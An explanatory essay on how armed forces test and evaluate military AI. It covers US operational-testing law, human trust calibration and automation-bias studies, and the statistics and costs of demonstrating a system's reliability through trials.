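# The underfunding of testing for military AI and its effect on trust

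## What testing, evaluation, verification and validation are

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of finding out what a system does and whether it is fit for its use. Armed forces have long done this work on aircraft and missiles, and now have to do it on artificial intelligence (AI). The term is used well beyond the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) uses it in research on how states buy military AI. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, reports that NATO's revised AI strategy includes a TEVV framework among its aims. American officials often call all four activities "test and evaluation".

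Armed forces are buying AI quickly, and many specialists think they spend too little on learning whether it works. If the specialists are right, soldiers have little evidence for deciding whether to act on a machine's output. Most of the public evidence on this question is American, because the United States publishes more than most states about how it tests weapons and what it pays for them.

### The four activities

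*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, which generates data about how a system behaves under stated conditions, from evaluation, which judges that data against stated criteria. It separates both from the decision to field a system, in which an authority outside the test organisation also weighs operational need, cost and schedule.

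In verification, testers check that a system meets its written specification. In validation, they check that it does what its users need in the conditions of use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets the second standard high: validation should take place "in the most realistic environment achievable". (Recent announcements call the same department the Department of War.)

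Suppose an army orders a small drone whose software must find military vehicles in camera images. The contract requires 95 percent accuracy on an agreed set of 10,000 images. During testing, the software labels 9,600 of these images correctly. During evaluation, the testers compare that 96 percent with the required 95 percent, look at where the 400 errors fall and judge them tolerable. The drone meets its specification, so it passes verification.

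The army then takes the drone on a winter exercise. The image set contains only summer photographs of unconcealed vehicles on open ground. The exercise takes place in snow, crews have draped nets over their vehicles, and the opposing side has put out inflatable decoys. The drone finds 60 of 100 real vehicles and reports 30 decoys as real. It fails validation because of a flaw in the image set, and therefore in the specification, even though the supplier kept to the contract and the earlier measurement was correct.

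Two standard measures describe what went wrong. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the drone finds, here 60 out of 100. Precision is the share of its reports that are right, here 60 out of 90, or 67 percent. Camouflage lowers recall and decoys lower precision. Accuracy, the share of all images that the software labels correctly, can hide both failures. If only 500 of the 10,000 images contain a vehicle, software that never reports one is 95 percent accurate and satisfies the contract. CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, recommends test data from conditions as close as possible to those of deployment. Such data would have revealed the problem in this example before winter.

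The term "validation" can be misleading. Machine learning developers use "validation data" to mean the examples with which they tune a model during training, and they draw these from the same population as the training data. A good score on them therefore doesn't show an army whether the model will work in snow if the training data included none.

### Who tests, and why it should not be the developer

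The manufacturer tests first. Government teams also carry out developmental testing during design and building, to find faults while engineers can still fix them. The Air Force Test Center does much of this testing for the US Air Force. The service set up the centre in 1951, partly to reduce the rate of aircraft accidents, according to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science.

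Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces, defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable when typical military users operate it. Developmental testers might fly the drone over a range with its engineers standing by, while operational testers would give it to an ordinary platoon to use in bad weather against a unit that is trying to fool it.

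American practice has separated operational testers from developers for half a century. In the early 1970s the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to give operational tests to commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users, and in 1983 Congress created the post of Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, as the National Academies recount. The Director's staff, the operational test office, are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the Director may take a view straight to the Secretary of Defense. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it. (The Pentagon has recently cut the office and ended its public test reports, as Terrill reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).)

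Under the U.S. Code, the Director must approve the operational test plan for a major weapons programme, including the money set aside for the test. A computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test. The contractor's employees may help conduct the test only in jobs that they would also do in combat. The department may not make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production until Congress has the Director's report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

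Independent testing guards more against bias than fraud. A developer's payments and schedule depend on a good result, and so does the career of the official who manages the programme. If they ran the tests, they could choose the weather, the terrain, the number of runs and the definition of a failure, and even honest people make such choices in their own favour. With software that learns, a developer who can see the test images may also tune the software to them, perhaps unintentionally, until the score reflects familiarity with those images more than skill at finding vehicles. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI, therefore requires an independent set of test data that testers withhold from developers. This set must share no examples with the training data and must include some that are unlike anything in the training data.

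Although the law distinguishes developmental from operational testing, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found no clear boundary between them for AI, whose developers work in short cycles and keep changing it after fielding. The study also found that the Air Force had not yet bought modern AI through a major programme, the kind subject to the strictest legal rules. Its AI had come from research projects, demonstrations and upgrades. The 2024 manual does cover AI that the department acquires by other routes. However, Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2026 to create an alternative test pathway for new capabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*.

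### Testing and research under one budget heading

For fiscal 2026, Congress authorised $145.7 billion for "research, development, test, and evaluation", out of $890 billion for national defence, according to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025). This budget heading covers work ranging from basic research to trials of nearly finished weapons. Critics who compare spending on testing with spending on research are therefore comparing parts of the same heading, and its total does not show how much goes to each.

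The rules on who pays make the division harder to see. Under the U.S. Code, the programme manager of a major system pays for its required operational tests out of the programme's own funds. In 2017 Congress ordered the department's senior test officials to develop a method for collecting consistent data on the cost of testing in major programmes.

### What military AI covers in 2026

Autonomy and AI overlap but differ. In the Department of Defense guidebook, autonomy means people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is a means of carrying it out. An uncrewed boat may run on hand-written rules without any machine learning, while a program that sorts satellite photographs may use AI but have little or no autonomy. Testers so measure both how well the AI component performs, for instance its recall, and how effective the whole system is on a mission.

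The drone's software is an example of target recognition, in which a model picks out objects of military interest from images or other sensor data. Uncrewed vehicles in the air, on the ground and at sea use AI to steer, avoid obstacles and choose what to do next. Decision-support software sorts reports, ranks threats or proposes courses of action, but it takes no physical action itself and leaves the decision to a person.

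The newest systems are agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps. They are often built around a large language model, use other software, and may keep a memory between sessions. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues note that officials promised to test it rigorously. However, the operational test manual that the Department of Defense issued in December 2024 excluded generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature.

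### Why learned behaviour is harder to test than written rules

A programmer could write the drone's software as rules, such as one that reports a tank if the object is longer than six metres, has tracks and carries a turret. A tester can read such rules, pick cases on either side of each threshold and trace a mistake to a line of code. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls AI of this older kind "just software" for testing purposes.

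In machine learning, nobody writes the rules. Developers collect thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its answers match the labels closely enough. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters and a language model billions. A tester has no written procedure to trace and generally cannot tell what any one parameter does. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, likened the output of such a model to a hunch.

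This makes results from tested cases a weaker guide to untested ones. A small change in the input, such as a shadow across a vehicle's bonnet, can change the model's answer, so a model that is right in two cases may be wrong in a case between them. The training data also need testing. The Department of Defense guidebook distinguishes coverage, which means having enough examples of every case the model must handle, from representativeness, which means having the same mix and correlations as the mission. Twenty snow scenes among 10,000 images would probably be poor coverage for a winter war, while a set in which half the images show snow would be unrepresentative of a desert war.

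Test results for machine learning can also become outdated. Developers retrain models as conditions change, and even training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a result from March may apply to software that nobody uses in June. For such reasons, Department of Defense test officials consider comprehensive testing of machine learning unrealistic and want assessment to continue after fielding.

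Agents add further difficulties. If an agent took 50 steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right, it would complete them all without error only about 60 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). This calculation is too simple, because each output becomes the next input, so the errors are not independent. An agent with a memory may also behave differently next week with no update from its developer. Richard and colleagues identified eight assumptions in 240 published test practices, including that behaviour repeats and that evidence stays current, and argued that agents weaken all eight. They inferred this from documents and the known properties of agents, without trials of any military agent, and classified programmes may have answers that outsiders cannot see.

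### The argument about underfunding

The argument that armed forces underfund testing, and so leave their personnel unable to judge the systems they use, combines several claims that different people have made for different purposes. It depends on a distinction between reliance, which is acting on what a system reports or does, and trust, which is an attitude towards the system. Someone could accept some of these claims and reject others, for example by agreeing that testing is underfunded but doubting that this is what misleads soldiers.

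1. Reliance should match reliability. People should act on a system's output to the extent that the system is reliable in the task and conditions at hand. Trust that rises and falls with reliability in this way is calibrated trust.

2. Users need test evidence to know a system's reliability before they use it. They cannot see it by inspecting the machine, and in combat they may have no safe chance to learn it by experience.

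3. Testing can supply that evidence. Enough trials, in conditions close enough to those of use, will show how reliable the system is and where its reliability ends.

4. Defence programmes fund too little testing. The National Academies committee called past test and evaluation "notoriously under-resourced" and wanted much greater investment for AI.

5. Trust is therefore misplaced. Without good evidence, some users trust a system more than its reliability warrants (overtrust) and others trust it less (undertrust).

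6. States could reduce the problem together, for example by sharing test methods, data or training. CSET's *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, includes TEVV among the fields in which the United States could work with its allies.

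## When trust in a machine is well placed

The first two claims in the argument about underfunding are that reliance should match reliability and that users need test evidence to achieve this. Both require distinguishing a person's trust in a machine and reliance on it from the machine's trustworthiness. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle et al., 2025) ties trustworthiness to a particular task and the needs of a particular user, so the same system may be trustworthy for one job and not for another.

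A soldier may rely on a system without trusting it, because of an order or because nothing better is available. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can also approve systems they themselves don't trust.

Many American defence writers prefer the phrase "justified confidence". The National Academies use it to mean the degree of certainty supported by direct evidence from design and operational tests. They expect users to build it up gradually, whereas people tend to treat trust in hardware as a yes-or-no matter.

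### When to act on an alert

How much confidence is enough depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a detector raises an alert and a soldier must decide whether to act on it. Acting on a correct alert gains B and acting on a false one costs C, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the chance that the alert is correct, the average result of acting is

pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero only when p is greater than C/(B + C). If hitting the wrong target is 19 times as bad as hitting the right one is good, then C = 19B and the threshold is 0.95. If the soldier only wants to send a second drone for a closer look, a false alert might do a ninth as much harm as a correct one does good, and the threshold falls to 0.10. The drone in the winter exercise, whose reports were right 67 percent of the time, would be reliable enough to justify sending a second drone but far too unreliable to justify a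 strike.

At a threshold of 0.95, an operator who believes that alerts are right 98 percent of the time will act on them. If the true figure is 90 percent, this is overtrust, and the operator loses an average of B per alert (0.90B − 0.10 × 19B). An operator who believes the figure is 80 percent when it is 97 will ignore the alerts. This is undertrust, and it forgoes an average gain of 0.40B per alert. A mistaken belief does no harm if it is on the same side of the threshold as the true figure, since an operator who believes 96 percent when the truth is 99 will still act on the alerts. Operators therefore don't need an exact figure, but when errors do great harm, a difference of a few percentage points can determine whether they should act.

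The calculation assumes that B and C are known and can be measured on the same scale, which is hard to accept when C includes civilian deaths. The law may also forbid a strike regardless of the average.

### Why an accuracy score is not enough

An operator cannot determine p from a detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector has 95 percent sensitivity (also called recall) and 95 percent specificity, so it correctly ignores 95 of every 100 non-targets. It examines 10,000 objects, of which 1 percent are targets.

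| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The detector is 95 percent accurate, yet only 95 of its 590 alerts, or about 16 percent, are correct. Targets are so rare that a small error rate on everything else produces far more false alerts than correct ones. When the detector gives no alert, it is right 99.95 percent of the time. A well-calibrated operator would therefore rely on it heavily when it gives no alert and hardly at all when it does.

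With this detector, p would reach 0.95 only if half of all the objects were targets. If targets remain at 1 percent, the detector would have to raise false alerts on no more than about one in 2,000 other objects to reach that figure. Testers can measure sensitivity and specificity on a range, although both may change with snow or decoys. Calculating p also requires the share of targets, which depends on where a unit is fighting. Its commander has to estimate that share from intelligence.

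Instead of calculating how often a system's alerts are right, an operator could count how often they turn out to be right in use. This is slow and can mislead. If 90 percent of a system's alerts are right, there is a 35 percent chance that the first ten will contain no errors.

### Knowing what a machine will do, and knowing why

So far trust has meant a belief about how often a machine is right. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) distinguish this kind of trust, which depends only on predictability and reliability, from a deeper kind that people place in one another, which comes from understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. They call the two "thin" and "thick" trust in their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. A soldier with thin trust knows what the other party will do, at least in familiar conditions. Thick trust includes knowing why, so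 the soldier can also guess what the other will do in conditions that neither has met before.

Thin trust, which rests on predictable behavior, is enough for a rifle or a truck. Soldiers need thick trust in each other, which rests on knowing each other's reasons and dispositions, because no training can cover every situation in a battle. Roff and Danks argue that autonomous weapons undermine thin trust because a weapon that adapts to new circumstances will sometimes behave in ways nobody has observed. They also argue that thick trust is ruled out, because the weapon may lack anything like human reasons and the way armed forces buy, train with and deploy weapons gives soldiers no chance to learn its dispositions. They conclude that greater autonomy will reduce trust, at least in the near future.

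They had in mind a machine that chooses and attacks targets without human help, recognises changes in its surroundings and plans beyond its immediate goal. The argument hardly applies to the drone's image software, whose users need only know how often it is right and in which conditions. Commanders can also avoid the dilemma by confining a weapon to conditions in which testers have found it predictable, though they would then give up some of the autonomy that made it attractive.

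Roff and Danks suggest three routes to thicker trust, and think that all three may be necessary. The weapon could train with the whole unit from the start, the development process could teach everyone involved how the weapon works, or a specialist soldier could act as its handler, as with a military dog. Wood (2026) develops the last idea in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, and argues that a system that adapts to its environment with incomplete information will never be wholly predictable, so its human partner needs familiarity and judgement, much as a dog's handler does. Calling people handlers, not users, also makes clear that they are responsible for what the system does. Wood presents the comparison as a starting point and accepts that it does not hold in every respect.

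Handlers learn about a dog by watching it in many situations over a long time, which amounts to an informal test. But a software update can change a machine's behaviour overnight, so what its handler learned may no longer hold. The proposal may make good use of evidence about a system, but it still depends on having that evidence.

### Rival definitions of "trustworthy"

Institutions that want trustworthy AI often mean different things by the term. The National Academies quote a definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, that includes reliability, safety and security but also privacy and fairness. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, considered the confusion serious enough to write working definitions for testers.

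Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, offers a definition that testers can use. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- With correct use, it dependably does its job well.
- With correct use, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
- The people who are supposed to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

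The third condition is easy to overlook. Tate cites AI systems that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but did not improve detection in ordinary practice. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this. The National Academies committee recommended that the Air Force adopt Tate's framework.

Wood objects to any single scale of trustworthiness. Wood draws on research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to separate performance trust (whether a machine is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). A drone that holds its fire when civilians are near will hit fewer targets than one that ignores them, so it looks less reliable if testers count only strikes. Peacekeepers and an armoured brigade could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same drone. Testers can resolve part of this disagreement by treating a strike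 that endangers civilians as a failure under Tate's second condition, but someone still has to decide what counts as undesirable.

How trustworthiness is defined also affects who gets to approve a system. In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025) expects engineers to define it as technical assurance, such as resistance to tampering with the training data, and lawyers and compliance officers to look for explainability and human control. Operators want equipment that is reliable, easy to use and robust in the field. Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, wants the operators' view to be decisive and wants Congress to require an assessment of their trust before an AI system enters production.

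Plummer is right that a system can pass every laboratory test and still be useless to a soldier. But several of the questions Plummer wants asked are questions for operational testers, such as whether the system works with a poor data connection and whether it fails gracefully. Operators' trust is also a risky standard by itself, because the operator who believed the figure was 98 percent when it was 90 would have passed the system.

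### What people do with information about testing

Test evidence can improve how people rely on a machine only if they respond to the evidence. Researchers look for two failures: automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting its advice despite good evidence for it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Sweden. In each of ten rounds, participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. In most rounds, an algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters described some of these advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task and others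 as still in testing and training.

Participants advised by an algorithm changed their answers about 1.7 percentage points more often when they read the better description, a small effect given the overall switching rate of 23 percent. Those whose general trust in AI was below the median paid the description little attention. Knowledge of AI made more difference. The estimated chance of switching on an algorithm's advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most.

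The experiment is weak evidence that test results hardly matter to people. The description contained no error rate and mixed testing with training. The experimenters also made the advice right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" advisers were no better than the others. They measured how much a vague assurance influences people, but could not measure whether accurate test results help them decide when to rely on a machine.

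Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had extensive testing behind it and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The civilians' figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (These figures combine human and algorithmic advisers. Elsewhere the paper puts overall switching about twice as high for both groups, so the contrast between them is more informative than the levels.)

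Cadets also followed wrong advice less often than civilians. In the easier rounds with an algorithm, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. The difference is more impressive because the cadets probably had more right answers to abandon, having scored 77 percent in practice to the civilians' 52 percent.

The paper's figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians, are less convincing. The cadet figure is based on 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which cadets had an algorithm as adviser. If the figure includes all those rounds, many of the apparent rejections of correct advice were cases in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

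It is unclear why the cadets responded to the description when the civilians did not. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may be the reason, but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at the task, knew more about AI and took part three years later. They all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

Higher-ranking officers also respond to stated performance, at least in hypothetical cases. Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room*. Each officer rated their trust in nine imaginary uses of AI in a large war. The uses varied at random in features such as precision, civilian casualties and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for systems of maximum precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.59 for moderate precision.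 Officers trusted systems that collected intelligence more than those that carried out strikes, which makes sense if mistakes in intelligence work do less harm. They also trusted AI more when it was under international regulation, although regulation alone is weak evidence of how often a system is right. Lushenko cites research by Miron and colleagues (2025) in which senior British officers weighed largely similar factors.

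The surveys suggest that people in the military pay attention to claims about testing and precision. But none of these experiments gave participants the true error rates of systems that differed in reliability and then checked whether they relied more on the more reliable ones. That is the evidence the second claim in the argument most needs.

### Training, experience and leadership

Some specialists think other things shape soldiers' trust more than test results do. Tate calls it "simply wrong" to believe that design and testing can build any important kind of trust into a system. Operators also need a suitable interface, training and time to get used to the machine. Horowitz and Kahn's results lend this some support. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers on an algorithm's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got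 none right. The description of testing made a much smaller difference.

People also bring attitudes from civilian life. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent of Americans. A gap this large can hardly come from test reports on military systems. The habits and rules that commanders set also affect whether their subordinates take up a new system.

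According to the National Academies, Air Force crews trust a new aircraft from the start because of the test community's 70-year record. They gain more confidence in it through classes, simulators and flights. They also rely on the testers' explicit warnings about the limits of its performance, and their classes cover how it is likely to fail and what to do when it does. AI does not yet have a comparable test record, and the committee thought this made it harder to gain crews' trust.

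The alternatives to test reports all depend on somebody knowing how the system performs. An instructor who teaches soldiers when to overrule a drone must know when it goes wrong. Simulator designers have to reproduce the system's typical mistakes, and a display that shows how certain the software is will mislead unless someone has compared the stated certainty with results. A commander who urges subordinates to use a system passes on a belief about it, which may be false. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with a biased operator. Training without a performance baseline could give a whole army the same misplaced confidence.

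Experience with a machine can also lead people to trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Presumably people stop checking a machine they almost never see fail.

The people who train soldiers, design the interface, write the procedures and approve the system need test evidence, but not every soldier has to see the data. Those people also need to use the evidence in their work, because evidence that stays in a report will not help anyone trust the system to the right degree.

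### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers must compare how much people trust a system with how reliable it is, for the same task and conditions. If an operator feels 90 percent sure of each of the drone's 90 winter reports and 60 of them are right, the operator is overconfident by about 23 percentage points. Testers can measure reliability. Konaev and colleagues describe measuring trust through questionnaires, observation of whether people follow the system's advice, and physical signs such as brain activity or facial expression. All three methods are indirect. People may follow advice because they were ordered to, for example, and physical signs of stress may have nothing to do with trust.

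In 2023 the Pentagon's research and engineering office set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), according to an official's conference remarks reported in GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness*. The centre works with all the American military services. Its *CaTE Guidebook for the Development and TEVV of LAWS to Promote Trustworthiness* (Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) gives recommendations for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that use machine learning. It covers both operators' trust and the systems' trustworthiness.

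An Army laboratory did the centre's research on soldiers. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top war game to live trials of armed drones and four-legged robots. Existing questionnaires drew mainly on civilians or on young personnel with little experience of operations, so the team wrote a new one about combat. Soldiers had to choose, among other things, between the AI and a "battle buddy" for actions such as covering fire. The first version did not work well, because the answers did not group together as the team would expect from a measure of trust and some questions confused the soldiers.

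One of the live trials came close to being the missing experiment. The team divided 18 soldiers into three groups, whose drones performed with varying success, and gave them trust questionnaires before and after. The trial ended when all three drones broke. The team was still analysing its data when it published.

Steinmetz and colleagues, most of them at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, score how much is known about a system. Their model has four levels for each of five areas: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. For performance, level 1 means nobody knows how well the system performs. Level 3 requires systematic evaluation on the user's own task, with some estimate of uncertainty, and level 4 also requires measurements of how well people do the job with the system's help. A high score means developers understand the system's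 performance, which may still be poor. An operator facing a threshold of 0.95 could use this information, because a claim of 97 percent precision deserves little weight if it was measured on a different task.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to track trust and trustworthiness together while people used a civilian chatbot for hiring, financial and legal questions. Their software estimated the user's trust from ratings and from whether the user accepted the chatbot's answers. It then subtracted an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness and issued a warning when the gap grew too wide. Over 15 sessions, the software registered changes in both. It responded to overtrust by having the chatbot explain itself, but in all six cases where someone corrected the chatbot's answer, the correction narrowed the gap. The estimate of trustworthiness was weaker than the estimate of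 trust. It came from a general benchmark score, adjusted by an observer's judgement, rather than from testing the chatbot on the user's task.

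## How much testing it takes to know that a system is reliable

Part of the argument about underfunding is that testing can show how reliable a system is. In principle it can, but the number of trials needed depends on how rare failures have to be. A few dozen trials can rule out a system that fails often, but showing that a system almost never fails can take thousands. The result also applies only to the version and conditions the testers chose.

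### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose an army will accept the drone only if it fails on fewer than 1 percent of missions. Call this limit p. If the drone's true failure rate were exactly p, its chance of completing one mission would be 1 − p, and its chance of completing n independent missions in a row would be (1 − p)^n. The testers want that chance to be no more than 5 percent, so that a drone this bad would seldom produce a clean record:

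(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a limit of 1 percent, the formula gives 298.1, so the testers need 299 missions without a failure. For a limit of 0.1 percent, they need 2,995. An engineering software package called "reliability" gives the same number.

With 95 percent confidence in this sense, a drone that fails at least 1 percent of the time has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The chance that a drone which passes is good also depends on what share of the drones were bad to begin with, as with the detector's alerts, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent.

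A single failure makes the test longer. If the testers allow one, they need the chance of either no failures or exactly one to be 5 percent or less:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

To show with 95 percent confidence that a drone fails on less than 1 percent of missions, testers need 299 missions with no failures or 473 with at most one. They have to choose between the two plans beforehand. If they plan for 299 missions but extend the test to 473 whenever they see one failure, a drone with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a 7.6 percent chance of passing, which is above the 5 percent that either plan alone allows.

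The shorter plan can also reject good drones. A drone that fails 0.1 percent of the time, a tenth of the rate the army allows, would have about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 missions. It would pass the longer plan 92 percent of the time.

### What a test budget buys

Live trials need range time, crews, targets and analysts. If each trial cost $50,000, to take an illustrative figure, 299 trials would cost about $15 million, 473 about $24 million and 2,995 about $150 million. Showing that a system's failure rate is ten times lower therefore costs about ten times as much, regardless of what the improvement cost to develop.

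Testers with a smaller budget can still learn something about a system's reliability. The table gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible, at 95 percent confidence, after a test with no failures.

| Budget | Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20 | 13.9% |
| $5 million | 100 | 3.0% |
| $15 million | 300 | 1.0% |
| $150 million | 3,000 | 0.1% |

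The last column is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. Quality Digest (2017), a trade publication, calls this the rule of three. After a $1 million test with no failures, the drone could still fail on one mission in eight.

Some decisions need far less evidence than others. In the earlier example, a strike was worthwhile only if at least 95 percent of the drone's alerts were correct. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 59 correct alerts in a row, which would cost about $3 million if each required a separate trial.

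Testers can also save money by accepting less confidence. STAT T&E COE (2013), a test statistics centre at the Air Force Institute of Technology, describes an imaginary drone programme that requires an average of 100 hours between failures. Its managers plan to allow one failure in 300 hours of testing, which gives 80 percent confidence. A drone that only just misses the requirement would pass about one time in five. Reaching 95 percent confidence while still allowing one failure would take about 475 hours.

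Measuring very rare failures takes an impractical amount of testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that autonomous cars did no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. The same fleet would need about 400 years to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent. The estimate takes longer for safer cars because they have fewer failures to count.

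Evidence gathered before a test can shorten it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with cautious assumptions about what engineers already know. In one example, this cut the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. But once the cars had caused deaths at the expected rate, every method in the study required a prohibitive number of miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Bloomfield and colleagues, likewise concludes that high prior confidence could make the testing feasible. Engineers may have good grounds for such confidence in a modified version of a familiar aircraft, but they have much weaker grounds for it with a newly trained model that nobody can inspect.

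### When the formula stops applying

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions are less likely to hold in war.

Suppose the testers fly all 299 missions on ten days, and the drone's success depends almost entirely on the day's light. They then have closer to ten observations than 299, and after ten successes, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 26 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when assessors are unsure whether trials are independent, a growing run of successes eventually lowers their confidence, because it could also come from a poor system whose results tend to repeat. A few isolated failures can raise their confidence, because they are evidence that one result does not determine the next.

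A failure rate is also an average over some mix of conditions, which software engineers call the operational profile (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*). If the drone fails 10 percent of the time in snow and never elsewhere, and 5 percent of its trials take place in snow, its average failure rate is 0.5 percent. But a brigade that uses it only in snow will see a failure rate of 10 percent.

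Testing every combination of conditions separately soon becomes unaffordable. Five factors, such as weather, light, terrain, camouflage and jamming, with three settings each, make 243 combinations. Running 299 trials of each would take 72,657 trials and cost the army about $3.6 billion. The Department of Defense estimates that the combinations for a real autonomous system could easily number in the billions or trillions.

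Test designers reduce the burden by choosing trials that cover every pair of settings at least once. This works well for finding faults, but it does not measure how often those faults will cause failures. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a test team can meet a coverage target and still not know the remaining risk. They cite research on large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. Testers could find and repair many such faults and hardly improve the system's reliability.

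An enemy makes the mix of conditions even harder to predict. If one pattern of camouflage netting defeats the drone but appears in only 1 percent of trials, the drone's average result can still look good. An enemy who discovers the pattern will put it on every vehicle. Random trials don't measure how the drone performs against an enemy who deliberately exploits its weaknesses, so testers also need adversarial trials, in which a skilled team tries to make it fail. Those trials can expose weaknesses, but they can't establish how often the drone would fail against a future enemy who tries something different.

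Retraining changes a system after it has been tested, so the earlier results may no longer apply. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that John Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects updates to military AI within hours or days. Older command software was updated every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. If an army updated the drone every week and repeated the $15 million test each time, it would spend about $780 million a year. It could save much of this by reusing evidence for parts that had not changed. The Department of Defense recommends isolating critical software from the rest, so that a minor change elsewhere needs only a small test. This works less well when the changed part is the model that recognises targets.

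### Simulation and the aircraft

Simulation lets testers cheaply run the drone's software through a million missions, including ones too dangerous to fly, and often much faster than real time. The Department of Defense recommends it for covering many conditions, but only as a complement to live testing.

If the drone fails on a real mission, then either it would also fail in a simulation of that mission or the simulator would wrongly predict success. So:

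real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of wrongly predicted successes

A million simulated missions without a failure would make the first term on the right tiny. But to show that the simulator wrongly predicts success on less than 1 percent of missions, testers would need 299 live missions without such an error, the same number as before. They can learn more from each live flight by also comparing its thousands of measurements of position, timing and confidence with the simulator's predictions. A mismatch can reveal a flaw in the simulator before that flaw makes it predict success for a mission that would fail. However, Zhao and colleagues find no rigorous way to turn a measure of realism into a measure of risk.

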